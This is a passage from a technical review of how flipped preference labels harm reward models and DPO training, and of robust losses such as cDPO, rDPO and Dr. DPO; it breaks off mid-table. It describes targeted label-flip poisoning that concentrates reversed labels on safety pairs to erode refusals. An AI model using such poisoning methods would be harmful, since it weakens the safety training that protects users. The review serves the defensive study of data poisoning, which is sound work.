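*SAFER* (2025, revised 2026) tests how reward models change when the reversed labels are concentrated on one kind of example. The researchers trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then reversed 0.5 to 5 percent of the labels, trained new models on the altered data, and measured pairwise accuracy on the safety and chat sections of RewardBench.

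The researchers compared three ways of choosing which labels to reverse. They chose "random" flips without regard to the content of the pairs. They chose "score-based" flips using the original reward model's scores, whatever the topic. For "safety" flips, they used an interpretability tool, which is designed to find meaningful patterns in a network's internal activity, to estimate how strongly each pair trained the model to prefer safe answers. They then reversed the labels on the pairs with the highest estimates.

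| Model | Flips | Safety, no flips | Safety, 0.5% | Safety, 1% | Safety, 2.5% | Safety, 5% | Chat, no flips | Chat, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Random | 92.3 | 93.2 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 89.4 | 84.1 |
| 1B | Score-based | 92.3 | 89.9 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 77.7 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| 1B | Safety | 92.3 | 83.1 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 71.8 | 89.4 | 91.3 |
| 3B | Random | 94.9 | 94.7 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 89.1 | 84.6 |
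| 3B | Score-based | 94.9 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 87.8 | 81.1 | 89.1 | 54.5 |
| 3B | Safety | 94.9 | 86.9 | 84.2 | 82.2 | 75.1 | 89.1 | 90.5 |

When 5 percent of the labels were flipped at random, both models' accuracy on safety stayed within a point of the original. When the same number of flips all fell on safety examples, accuracy on safety dropped by about 20 points, while accuracy on chat rose slightly. The drop amounted to 49 percent of the 1B model's lead over random guessing and 44 percent of the 3B model's. The safety section has 740 pairs and the chat section 358, which gives a standard error of 1 to 2 points for most of these scores. The drop in safety is therefore too large to be chance, although the small rises in chat could be.

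Much of the damage came from very few pairs. Reversing the top 0.5 percent, or about 510 pairs, lowered the 1B model's results by 9 points and the 3B model's by 8. Reversing the next 4,600 lowered them by another 11 or 12 points.

Unlike in the faulty import, almost all of the training pairs here concern safety, so even within that topic only about 5 percent of the labels were wrong. That is well below the one-half limit, so the topic as a whole should have been fine, and both models still ordered most safety pairs correctly. The damage probably came from a narrower group of pairs. The pairs that rank highest tend to contrast a plain refusal with plain compliance, such as refusing to reveal a man's credit card details and making some up. Many of RewardBench's safety pairs test the same contrast. If most of the training pairs that teach it were reversed, the model could get that contrast wrong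 while still learning subtler distinctions from the rest. The paper doesn't give flip rates for different kinds of safety pair, so this explanation is hard to check. If it's right, a developer who calculated the flip rate for each topic could still miss the problem.

Flipping 5 percent of the labels at random hardly changed the safety score but lowered the chat score by 5 points in both models. By the usual rule, that many random flips removes only as much information as losing about a fifth of the data. The drop amounts to 16 to 19 of the 358 chat pairs, so some of it may be chance, though its appearance at both model sizes suggests that chance is not the whole explanation. Perhaps a safety dataset contains so little ordinary conversation that a few wrong labels matter more. A developer who tested only chat would have noticed the random flips but missed the safety flips, which did far more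 harm to safety.

Score-based flips would have been hard to miss, because they pushed chat almost down to guessing.

The result also depends on how well the selection works. The researchers tried eleven variants of their method on the 1B model, and 5 percent flips left safety between 63.4 and 80.1 percent, with chat never below 86, so the main finding doesn't depend on one setting. But when they selected pairs using GPT-4o-mini's ratings instead, 5 percent flips left safety at 91.9 percent and lowered chat to 76.8, so the AI judge's ratings did not pick out the pairs that mattered most to the reward model.

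### How much the SAFER result can support

The researchers deliberately looked for the most influential pairs, which a tired annotator or a faulty script wouldn't do. The 20-point fall is therefore probably much larger than a typical accident would cause at the same flip rate. But an accident can be worse if it flips many more labels, as when a script reverses a whole file.

Like the other RewardBench results, the scores don't measure how often a language model trained with these reward models would comply with a harmful request. The researchers tested only small models and only safety, and they list both as limitations.

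The labels were also imperfect before anyone reversed them. In one of the paper's examples, the chosen answer explains how to use someone's personal information without getting caught, and the rejected answer advises against it. There may be many more like it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and found that 82.2 percent of the chosen answers were unsafe. Only 16 percent of the pairs had a safe answer chosen over an unsafe one. The dataset marks the *safer* of two answers, so a label can be correct by that standard and still train a model to comply with harmful requests.

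An ordinary search for label errors might miss this problem, because a label can be consistent with all the others and still be the wrong thing to train on. When Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool for finding likely label errors, on PKU-SafeRLHF's data, it flagged only 1.4 percent of the samples.

SAFER also reports the effect of removing the pairs that seemed to contribute least to safety or to work against it. Removing 4 percent of the pairs this way raised safety from 92.3 to 94.2 percent in the 1B model and from 94.9 to 96.5 percent in the 3B model. Removing a random 4 percent gave 93.0 percent in the 1B model and 94.3 percent in the 3B model. The gains from targeted removal are much smaller than the losses from reversing a similar number of pairs, partly because the models were already near the top of the scale. Reversing a good pair also does more harm than deleting it, since the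 model loses a correct example and gains a wrong one.

### Reversed safety labels in a language model

Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) trained language models instead of reward models in *One Goal, Many Challenges*. They reversed labels on pairs about harmful requests in Anthropic's data, then used DPO and several alternatives to tune Llama-2-7B on it. A reward model trained on unaltered data scored the tuned models' answers to 250 harmful prompts, giving higher scores to more harmful answers.

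The DPO model scored 3.51 for harmfulness with 5 percent noise and 3.67 with 15 percent. One alternative, rDPO, corrects the loss on the assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. It scored slightly better than DPO with 5 percent noise (3.38) but worse with 15 percent (3.96). The worse score is plausible because a correction for random flips increases the influence of all the labels, including those that are consistently wrong. But the differences are small, and another method, cDPO, improved from 3.76 to 3.28 as the noise increased, so some of the variation is probably chance.

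Afzali and colleagues' own method, CNRPO, had the lowest score at every noise level, from 2.54 to 2.94. It needs an extra set of examples that show the bias. The model first learns to imitate the bias on command, then trains on the main dataset while moving away from that behavior.

In another experiment, they mixed three kinds of pairs: correctly labeled pairs about ordinary requests, pairs about harmful requests with every label reversed, and pairs whose chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one. No loss function can recover the right preference for harmful requests from such data alone, because every label on them is wrong. DPO and the three standard alternatives scored almost the same for harmfulness, between 2.49 and 2.62, while CNRPO scored 2.21. CNRPO's extra examples provided information that the main dataset didn't contain.

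These results show which methods did better, but not how much harm the reversed labels did, because they include no comparison with a model trained on the original labels.

### Flips tied to the length of an answer

Wrong labels can also depend on a feature that appears in every topic. Length is a likely one, since annotators often disagree about it, and *When Human Preferences Flip* includes it among the features used to estimate the chance that a label is flipped.

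Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested length-dependent flips as part of their work on a method called GAPO (geometric anchor preference optimization). GAPO tries to give less influence to pairs whose margins are fragile. For each batch of pairs, it goes through these steps:

1. It calculates each pair's margin, using the average log-probability per token so that long answers don't count for more.
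2. It finds the small change to the model's parameters that would reduce the batch's average margin fastest, and applies that change temporarily.
3. It measures how far each pair's margin falls. This is the pair's anchor gap, $\Gamma_i$.
4. It restores the parameters and trains on the batch, giving each pair the weight $w_i = \beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Gamma_i)$, where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The further a pair's margin fell, the less it counts.

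Cho and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and flipped labels either at random or in a way that favored shorter answers. They compared GAPO with ordinary DPO and with Dr. DPO, a robust version that gives less weight to pairs that the model finds hard to fit. The table shows pairwise accuracy:

| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
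|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

Reversing 10 percent of the labels at random lowered DPO's score by one point, while reversing 10 percent according to length lowered it by almost 12, to barely better than guessing. The DPO scores then rose slightly at 20 percent, which suggests that individual scores could be off by a few points. The gap between random and length-based flips is much larger than that at most flip rates.

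Dr. DPO did better than DPO at every rate of random flips, and also with 10 percent length-dependent flips. With 20 percent or more length-dependent flips, it did worse than DPO and ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly. A likely reason is that Dr. DPO relies on wrong labels being exceptions. Once a model has learned to prefer shorter answers, the pairs that fit poorly are the correctly labelled ones in which the longer answer won. Dr. DPO then gives less weight to these pairs, which could correct the mistake.

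A rough calculation shows how soon this could happen. Suppose the longer answer was originally chosen in half of the pairs, and every flip changes the choice from the longer answer to the shorter one. Flipping 20 percent of all labels would then reverse 40 percent of the pairs in which the longer answer was chosen, and flipping 30 percent would reverse 60 percent of them. Those pairs reach the one-half limit when 25 percent of all labels are flipped. The shorter answer is then chosen in three quarters of all pairs, which makes length a very easy shortcut to learn.

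GAPO did best with up to 30 percent length-dependent flips, but at 40 percent it only tied with DPO. It is also weak at telling wrong labels from right ones. In a run on Mistral-7B with 20 percent random flips, flipped pairs ended the first epoch with 16.9 percent less weight than the others. Flipped pairs made up 30.1 percent of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights and 16.9 percent of the fifth with the highest, so most of the pairs that GAPO reduced most had not been flipped.

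Even where the flips were random, GAPO didn't prevent most of the loss. Before any preference tuning, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 17.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Tuning with GAPO on UltraFeedback raised the score to 35.7 percent with the original labels but only to 27.8 percent with 20 percent of them flipped. The flips removed 42 percent of the gain, close to the 40 percent expected if the gain shrank by the factor $1-2f$. SimPO, a simpler method that also uses the average log-probability per token, lost 47 percent of its gain. GAPO takes about twice as long per training step as SimPO.

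Afzali and colleagues tested the opposite bias, towards longer answers, on UltraFeedback. With 30 percent noise, rDPO produced the longest answers, averaging 450 tokens, and had the highest win rate against the dataset's reference answers, 57.0 percent. DPO's answers averaged 407 tokens and won 36.2 percent of the time, while CNRPO's averaged 363 and won 48.9 percent. With 50 percent noise, rDPO's answers grew to 472 tokens and its win rate rose to 58.3 percent. GPT-4 judged these comparisons and may itself have favored longer answers, in which case the extra length caused by the bias would have raised the win rate.

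### Why the type of noise seemed not to matter in 2024

Gao and colleagues concluded that the noise rate determines the harm and the type of noise makes little difference. The results above seem to contradict this, but in all three types of noise that Gao and colleagues tested, the better answer in every pair is still more likely than not to be labeled as preferred at any noise rate below 50 percent.

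Random flips, by definition, don't depend on an example's topic or attributes. When the errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the better answer is still slightly more likely to be chosen, even at a high temperature. When the errors come from random noise in the scores, the noise is as likely to help one answer as the other, so the better answer keeps its advantage on average. None of these types of error singles out a topic or attribute, so none can teach the model a consistent preference for harmful or short answers.

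Wrong labels can be concentrated by difficulty, as when they fall mostly on close pairs, or by subject, as when they fall mostly on harmful requests. *Aligning to Illusions* aims some of its label swaps at close or clear pairs, so it sorts them by difficulty, not subject.

The measurement would have hidden a concentrated error anyway, because Gao and colleagues report only one average win rate for each task, and neither task was about refusing harmful requests. If 5 percent of the test prompts had been harmful requests, and the model had gone from winning every comparison on them to losing every one, its average win rate would have fallen by only 5 points. A developer looking at their curve could easily mistake that drop for the effect of slightly more random noise.

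## How do robust loss functions for DPO work?

A robust loss is a training objective designed to reduce the harm from wrong labels. It changes the formula that scores each preference pair without changing the data or the model. Three robust versions of DPO, called conservative DPO (cDPO), robust DPO (rDPO) and distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO), appear in many comparisons. Their designers tested them on randomly flipped labels, which are a milder problem than a script that reverses the labels on harmful requests.

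### What plain DPO does with a reversed pair

Let $m$ be the reward margin of the truly better answer over the worse one. A correct label gives the loss $L = -\log \sigma(m)$ and a reversed label gives $L' = -\log \sigma(-m)$. Their slopes show how hard each label pushes on the margin:

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{dL'}{dm} = \sigma(m)$$

Gradient descent raises the margin $m$ in proportion to $\sigma(-m)$ when a label is correct and lowers it in proportion to $\sigma(m)$ when the label is reversed. One reversed label therefore has as large an effect on the margin as $e^m$ correct ones, which is about 7 at a margin of 2 and 55 at a margin of 4.

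Rafailov and colleagues built this weighting into DPO to concentrate training on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Without it, the language model could degenerate. But the weighting can't distinguish pairs that the model hasn't learned yet from pairs with wrong labels.

The two forces always add up to one, so reversing a label changes the force on the margin by the same amount at every stage of training. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, apply this to log-linear models, which amount to training only a network's last layer. In these models, reversing a pair shifts its gradient by a fixed vector, $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' features. The damage from a flip therefore doesn't grow as the model learns, but the force from the correct labels weakens until it barely opposes the force from the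 reversed ones.

### Conservative DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit cDPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors. It starts from an assumption that a share $f$ of the labels flipped at random. If $m$ is now the margin of the answer *recorded* as chosen, the chance of seeing that record is $(1-f)\sigma(m) + f\sigma(-m)$, and the exact loss is minus the logarithm of this sum. cDPO takes the logarithm of each part first and then averages:

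$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-f)\,L + f\,L'$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss on the recorded label and $L'$ is the loss with that label reversed. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so cDPO's loss is never below the exact one. With $f = 0.2$, cDPO trains the model toward an 80 percent probability that the chosen answer is better and a 20 percent probability that the rejected one is, which is standard label smoothing.

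The slope shows what this does:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}}{dm} = -(1-f)\,\sigma(-m) + f\,\sigma(m) = -\big(\sigma(-m) - f\big)$$

The push is DPO's push minus $f$. It reaches zero when $\sigma(-m) = f$, which means

$$m = \ln\frac{1-f}{f}$$

The cDPO loss is lowest at a margin of 2.20 for $f = 0.1$, 1.39 for $f = 0.2$ and 0.41 for $f = 0.4$. Training with cDPO reduces any margin above that value, which limits the harm from memorizing wrong labels. At $f = 0.2$, a model that fits a reversed label as closely as possible has a margin of only 1.39 in the wrong direction, whereas plain DPO sets no limit.

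But cDPO doesn't undo the effect of the flips on what the model learns from many similar pairs. In the earlier example, 90 percent of annotators prefer one answer, but flipping 20 percent of the labels lowers that answer's share to 74 percent and plain DPO's margin from 2.20 to 1.05. cDPO lowers the 74 percent target again, to $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.74 = 64.4$ percent, which shrinks the margin further to 0.59.

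### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues object that cDPO's loss on noisy labels doesn't average out to DPO's loss on clean ones. Their rDPO does, because it subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it and then rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-f)\,L - f\,L'}{1-2f}$$

To see why this works, take one pair and let $L$ be the loss with its correct label and $L'$ the loss with its reversed label. With probability $1-f$ the dataset shows the correct label, and rDPO gives $\frac{(1-f)L - fL'}{1-2f}$. With probability $f$ it shows the reversed label, and $L$ and $L'$ change places. The average is

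$$\frac{(1-f)\big[(1-f)L - fL'\big] + f\big[(1-f)L' - fL\big]}{1-2f} = \frac{\big[(1-f)^2 - f^2\big]L}{1-2f} = L$$

The two $L'$ terms cancel, and $(1-f)^2 - f^2$ equals $1-2f$, so the corrected loss on noisy data equals the clean loss on average. When 20 percent of labels are flipped, the weights on $L$ and $L'$ are 1.33 and −0.33, the same as in CleanRM's correction for labels on single answers.

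It may seem odd that this helps, since rDPO gives *every* label more influence, including the reversed ones. Chowdhury and colleagues show that its push is DPO's push plus $f/(1-2f)$, which is one third at 20 percent flips. Adding the same amount to every label raises the weak push of the correct labels proportionally much more. Here are the pushes at a margin of 2 when one label in five is wrong:

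| Loss, with $f = 0.2$ | One correct label | One reversed label | Four correct and one reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.12 | −0.88 | −0.40 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| rDPO | +0.45 | −1.21 | +0.60 |

Plain DPO with five correct labels would also give +0.60. So rDPO raises the margin as much as clean data would, while DPO and cDPO lower it.

Like cDPO, the exact loss it approximates doesn't average to the clean loss, and Chowdhury and colleagues criticize both for this. That seems too harsh on the exact loss, because where a loss has its minimum matters more in the end. With plenty of data, the exact loss is lowest when $(1-f)\sigma(m) + f\sigma(-m)$ matches the observed share of labels, which happens at the true margin, while cDPO's minimum moves away from that margin.

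The names cDPO and rDPO are easy to mix up. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints cDPO's formula, with the plus sign, and calls it rDPO. Hugging Face's TRL is a widely used library for preference tuning. In an older version of its *TRL documentation*, the "label_smoothing" setting supplied the assumed flip rate for both losses, and a separate option switched from cDPO to rDPO. The newer page, *DPO Trainer*, describes the setting only for rDPO and one unrelated method. Developers who read that a model "used robust DPO with a rate of 0.1" can check the sign in the code to see which loss it used.

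### Why the corrected loss is noisy

rDPO's loss matches the clean-label loss on average, but its individual values vary widely, and more so at higher flip rates. For a pair with a true margin of 2, $L$ is 0.13 and $L'$ is 2.13. At 20 percent flips, rDPO's loss on this pair is −0.54 if the recorded label is correct and 2.79 if it is reversed. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average 0.13. At 40 percent flips, the weights on $L$ and $L'$ become 3 and −2, so the loss is either −3.87 or 6.13, still with an average of 0.13.

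The difference between $L$ and $L'$ is exactly the margin, so the standard deviation of rDPO's loss on a pair is

$$\frac{\sqrt{f(1-f)}}{1-2f}\,|m|$$

For a margin of 2, this is 0.75 at 10 percent flips, 1.33 at 20 percent and 4.90 at 40 percent. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the variance stays bounded without the division by $1-2f$, which doesn't affect where the minimum is. But removing the division also shrinks the average signal by the same factor, so the noise is just as large relative to the signal.

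Their error bound has the same factor. For log-linear models it is

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\| = O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma\beta(1-2f)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right)$$

The left side is the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones, $d$ is the number of parameters, and $n$ is the number of pairs. $\lambda_{\min}$ is small if the pairs barely cover some direction in the feature space. $\gamma$ is the smallest slope the sigmoid can have, and it is tiny if margins can get very large. To keep the bound the same, a developer needs $1/(1-2f)^2$ times as many pairs as with clean labels. The general theory of random flips gives the same factor, and rDPO doesn't reduce it.

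The proof assumes that the true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that every label flips independently with the same known probability below one half, that features and parameters are bounded, and that the pairs cover every direction in feature space. A second theorem turns the distance into a bound on lost reward, provided the starting model also produces sufficiently varied answers. For full neural networks, the bound gains a term that doesn't vanish with more data, so it is not very informative about an actual language model. It is also only an upper limit on rDPO's error, so it doesn't prove that plain DPO does worse.

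### What the tests of robust DPO measured

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on film reviews from IMDb. They gave GPT2-large the first 20 tokens of a review and trained it to finish the review positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences and scored the results. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed clearly, flipped each label with a probability of 40 percent and trained on 10,000 of these pairs.

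After 1,000 steps, the model trained with rDPO had an average score of 0.99, the same as one trained with DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, plain DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. The classifier seems to have scored nearly every review close to 0 or 1, so 0.88 means that about one review in eight came out negative. A second test used PPO with a separately trained reward model. There the ordinary loss scored 0.78, the conservative one 0.87 and the robust one 0.94, so the conservative loss improved on the ordinary one with PPO but did worse than it with DPO.

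This task favors rDPO. The model has only one preference to learn, "be more positive", so a loss that restores the size of the margin gets most of the available benefit. The 10,000 pairs are plenty for learning that preference, and the researchers knew the flip rate because they had chosen it.

They also tuned models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without flipping any labels. Since they didn't know the data's flip rate, they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best pairwise accuracy. With that setting, Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers improved by 51.2 percent over the starting model, compared with 45.8 percent for DPO and 39.2 percent for cDPO. The methods ranked in the same order on GPT2-large, with smaller gaps. The comparison slightly favors rDPO, because cDPO used the rate that had worked best for rDPO.

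### Dr. DPO

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* introduced Dr. DPO to avoid having to state a flip rate. Its loss over $n$ pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(\frac{\log \sigma(m_i)}{\beta'}\right)\right)$$

where $m_i$ is the margin of the answer recorded as chosen, and $\beta'$ is a new parameter, separate from DPO's $\beta$. At the default $\beta' = 1$, the exponential and the inner logarithm cancel. The loss is then minus the logarithm of the *average probability* that the model gives to the recorded labels, whereas DPO averages the logarithms. A label that the model finds nearly impossible makes one logarithm hugely negative, but it can lower an average probability by only $1/n$.

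The gradient multiplies each pair's usual DPO push by a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{\sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}}{\text{average of } \sigma(m_j)^{1/\beta'} \text{ over all pairs}}$$

The loss gives more weight to pairs whose labels agree with the model and less to pairs whose labels contradict it. In the paper's small example, with $\beta' = 0.1$, a label with a 90 percent chance under the model gets a weight of 2, and one with a 37 percent chance gets almost no weight.

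Combining the weight with DPO's own push shows what $\beta'$ controls. If the model ranks the better answer higher by a margin $m$, a reversed label pushes $e^{m(1-1/\beta')}$ times as hard as a correct one. At a margin of 2:

| $\beta'$ | Push of a reversed label relative to a correct one |
|---|---|
| Very large (plain DPO) | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |

At the default setting, a reversed label pushes the margin down exactly as hard as a correct label pushes it up, whatever the margin's current size, so correct labels always prevail when they are the majority. The margin therefore has no natural stopping point. When 74 percent of the labels favor one response, the margin keeps growing past its true value of 2.20 for as long as training lasts, though more and more slowly.

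A smaller $\beta'$ further reduces the influence of labels that contradict the model's current preference, but it can also reinforce a mistake. With $\beta' = 0.5$ and the same 74 percent of labels favoring the better answer, a model that starts out preferring the worse answer by more than 1.05 moves further in the wrong direction, because the loss treats the correct labels as outliers.

The name Dr. DPO is somewhat misleading, because distributionally robust optimization usually minimizes the loss under the reweighting of the data that makes it largest. Dr. DPO's formula comes from finding the reweighting, within a limited distance of the original data, that makes the loss smallest. In effect, the method assumes that the most plausible labels are the correct ones.

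### Dr. DPO's own test

In 2024 its developers compared the losses on Pythia-2.8B, using about 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic's data with up to 40 percent of the labels flipped at random. They measured pairwise accuracy, and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the dataset's chosen ones:

| Loss | Accuracy, no flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
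|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 61.5 | 58.7 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every flip rate, but it still lost 7.4 points between no flips and 40 percent flips, compared with 8.4 for DPO, 8.2 for cDPO and 7.3 for rDPO. It led DPO by 3.6 points at 40 percent flips, but it already led by 2.6 points with no flips. Its developers take that initial lead as a sign that the dataset already contained wrong labels, which is plausible, but Dr. DPO might also train faster or better for unrelated reasons. In some later comparisons, these robust losses do no better than DPO at 40 percent flips.

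The win rates are harder to believe, because Dr. DPO's win rate rose by 5 points when 40 percent of the labels were flipped, while its accuracy fell by more than 7 points. Flipping labels at random shouldn't make a model's answers better, so either the win rate varies by several points for other reasons, or it depends on something accuracy doesn't measure. The developers checked one possible explanation, that Dr. DPO had moved further from the starting model, and found that it had moved slightly less than DPO (a KL divergence of 7.96 against 8.32).

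Neither this test nor Chowdhury and colleagues' measured harmlessness or honesty separately. Anthropic's data include pairs about harmful requests, but both papers report averages over the whole test set, and a sentiment score doesn't show whether a review is true. These results don't show that any of the three losses would protect a model's refusals or its truthfulness.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

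rDPO needs the true flip rate, and nobody knows that rate for a real dataset. Suppose a developer assumes a rate $g$. If an answer wins a share $q$ of the recorded labels, rDPO aims for the margin at which

$$\sigma(m) = \frac{q-g}{1-2g}$$

If $g$ is right, this is the share that would have preferred the answer without any flips. The table shows where the margin settles when the real flip rate is 20 percent and the developer assumes something else:

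| True preference for the better answer | Assume 0% (plain DPO) | Assume 10% | Assume 20% (correct) | Assume 25% | Assume 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 3.89 | No limit |
| 99% | 1.35 | 1.88 | 4.60 | No limit | No limit |

If the assumed rate is too low, the correction is incomplete but still helps. If it is too high, the target on clear-cut pairs rises above 100 percent, which no margin can reach, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows until training ends. Guessing too low is therefore safer. Guessing too high does less harm with cDPO, because it only makes the margin stop growing sooner.

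rDPO can run away even at the correct rate if the model memorizes individual labels. Its push on a single pair never drops below $f/(1-2f)$, which is 0.33 at 20 percent flips and 2 at 40 percent, so every memorized label keeps pulling, whether right or wrong. The proof avoids this problem by putting a limit on the size of the parameters. In practice, a developer using rDPO has more reason than usual to train for only one or two passes.

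A published disagreement rate is a poor estimate of the flip rate. Two judges who disagree on 30 percent of pairs may each be reporting a real preference, and the Bradley-Terry model already allows for that. rDPO's $f$ is meant to cover only labeling errors beyond this disagreement. This may be why 0.1 worked best on Anthropic's data, although Im and Li put the noise there at 25 to 30 percent. Hugging Face also gives 0.1 as a typical value. In experiments, a researcher can also set $f$ too low. Someone who flips 20 percent of the labels in a dataset where 10 percent were already wrong should assume a flip rate of 26 percent.

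Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, but accuracy on held-out pairs is a weak guide. Rearranging the formula above gives

$$\sigma(m) - \tfrac12 = \frac{q - \tfrac12}{1-2g}$$

so with plentiful data, no assumed rate below one half changes *which* answer the model prefers. It only changes by how much. The same is true of cDPO. As *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* points out, methods built on one overall flip rate treat all pairs alike, so they can't tell which labels are wrong. Any gain in pairwise accuracy must come from limited data, a limited model or unfinished training.

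For close pairs, rDPO has about the same effect as lowering DPO's $\beta$, so a fair test would also try plain DPO with a lower $\beta$. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* tested lower values of $\beta$ on film reviews with 40 percent of the labels flipped, and none restored DPO's performance on clean labels. So the two methods aren't interchangeable there, perhaps because most of those pairs were clear-cut.

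### When the flips aren't random

These corrections fail if the flip rate depends on the pair. The faulty import left the safe answer with only 42 percent of the labels on harmful requests. Setting rDPO's rate to the overall 3 percent lowers the safe answer's target to 41.5 percent, so the model prefers the harmful answer slightly more. cDPO raises the target to 42.5 percent, but neither method can get it above one half. *When Human Preferences Flip* makes the general point that a uniform correction can't reverse a suspect pair.

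Dr. DPO discounts some pairs more than others, on the assumption that a label is probably wrong if the model gives it a low probability. But a correct label can also have a low probability if it teaches the model something it doesn't do yet. If a model tends to comply with a certain kind of request, the first pairs Dr. DPO discounts are those that teach it to refuse. Consistent errors, such as flips that always favor the shorter answer, can also make it discount correct labels.

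The flip rate can also depend on the direction of the vote. Suppose a script reverses 40 percent of the votes for safe answers and none of the others. Where 90 percent of annotators prefer the safe answer, it keeps 54 percent of the labels. The overall flip rate is 36 percent, and rDPO with that rate recovers a preference of only 64 percent. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) works with two separate rates, $\varepsilon_0$ for votes lost and $\varepsilon_1$ for votes gained:

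$$q = (1-\varepsilon_0)P + \varepsilon_1(1-P)$$

With $\varepsilon_0 = 0.4$ and $\varepsilon_1 = 0$, solving for $P$ recovers the 90 percent. But the developer has to know two rates instead of one, and which direction each applies to.

Yang and colleagues assume only that at most $K$ labels are flipped, not that the flips are random. Their method, Trim-K, uses the fixed shift in the gradient that reversing a label causes. The size of this shift doesn't depend on which answer the label favors, so Trim-K can calculate it for every pair before training and remove the $K$ pairs with the largest shifts. If the dataset starts with $N$ pairs and $\delta$ is the largest shift among those that remain, an attacker's surviving flips can move the average gradient by at most $K\delta/(N-K)$. A softer version reduces the weight of pairs with large shifts instead of deleting them.

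The guarantee covers any choice of up to $K$ flips, including a deliberate attack. But even when every label is correct, the method removes the pairs whose two answers differ most in the model's features, and these may include the clearest examples in the dataset. Yang and colleagues find that deleting pairs helps most when the flips fall on high-impact pairs. Their theory applies to log-linear models, and for other models they report only preliminary experiments with small networks.

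## How do newer methods find individual wrong labels, and how well?

cDPO and rDPO apply the same correction to every pair, so they can't tell a developer which labels are wrong. Since 2024, researchers have developed methods that try to judge labels one at a time. They rely on indirect evidence, such as a label that keeps contradicting the model, an annotator who often seems to be wrong, or outside judges who disagree. A method can then discard the suspect pair, give it less weight or reverse its label.

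Many of these methods score higher than plain DPO when labels are flipped at random, but a higher score doesn't prove that a method found the flipped labels. There is also little evidence that these methods keep a model harmless.

### Labels with a persistently high loss

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tracked the loss on each pair while training a reward model on Anthropic's data. Some high-loss pairs were obviously mislabeled. In one, the chosen answer explains how to steal a neighbor's jewelry, and the rejected answer declines to give advice. But a high loss doesn't prove that a label is wrong. They put half of all pairs in the high-loss group, so if a quarter of the dataset's labels are wrong, at least half of that group is labeled correctly.

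Filtering by loss can also be circular. Once a reward model has learned a mistake, the correct labels that contradict it have a high loss. If the model drops those labels from its own training data, the mistake gets stronger. Zhang and colleagues' solution, collaborative reward modeling (CRM), trains two reward models that filter each other's data:

1. At the start of each pass through the data, sort the pairs by margin, so that training goes from easy pairs to hard ones.
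2. In each batch, have each reward model pick the 70 or 80 percent of pairs on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Train each model on the pairs that the other one picked.
4. At the end, keep whichever model does better on held-out pairs.

The share to drop depends on the noise rate. The researchers suggest estimating that rate by relabeling a random 5 percent of the data.

They compared CRM with ordinary training, with cDPO and rDPO adapted to reward models, and with ROPO, another method that filters by loss. The table shows pairwise accuracy averaged over five tests:

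| Labels flipped at random | Ordinary | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
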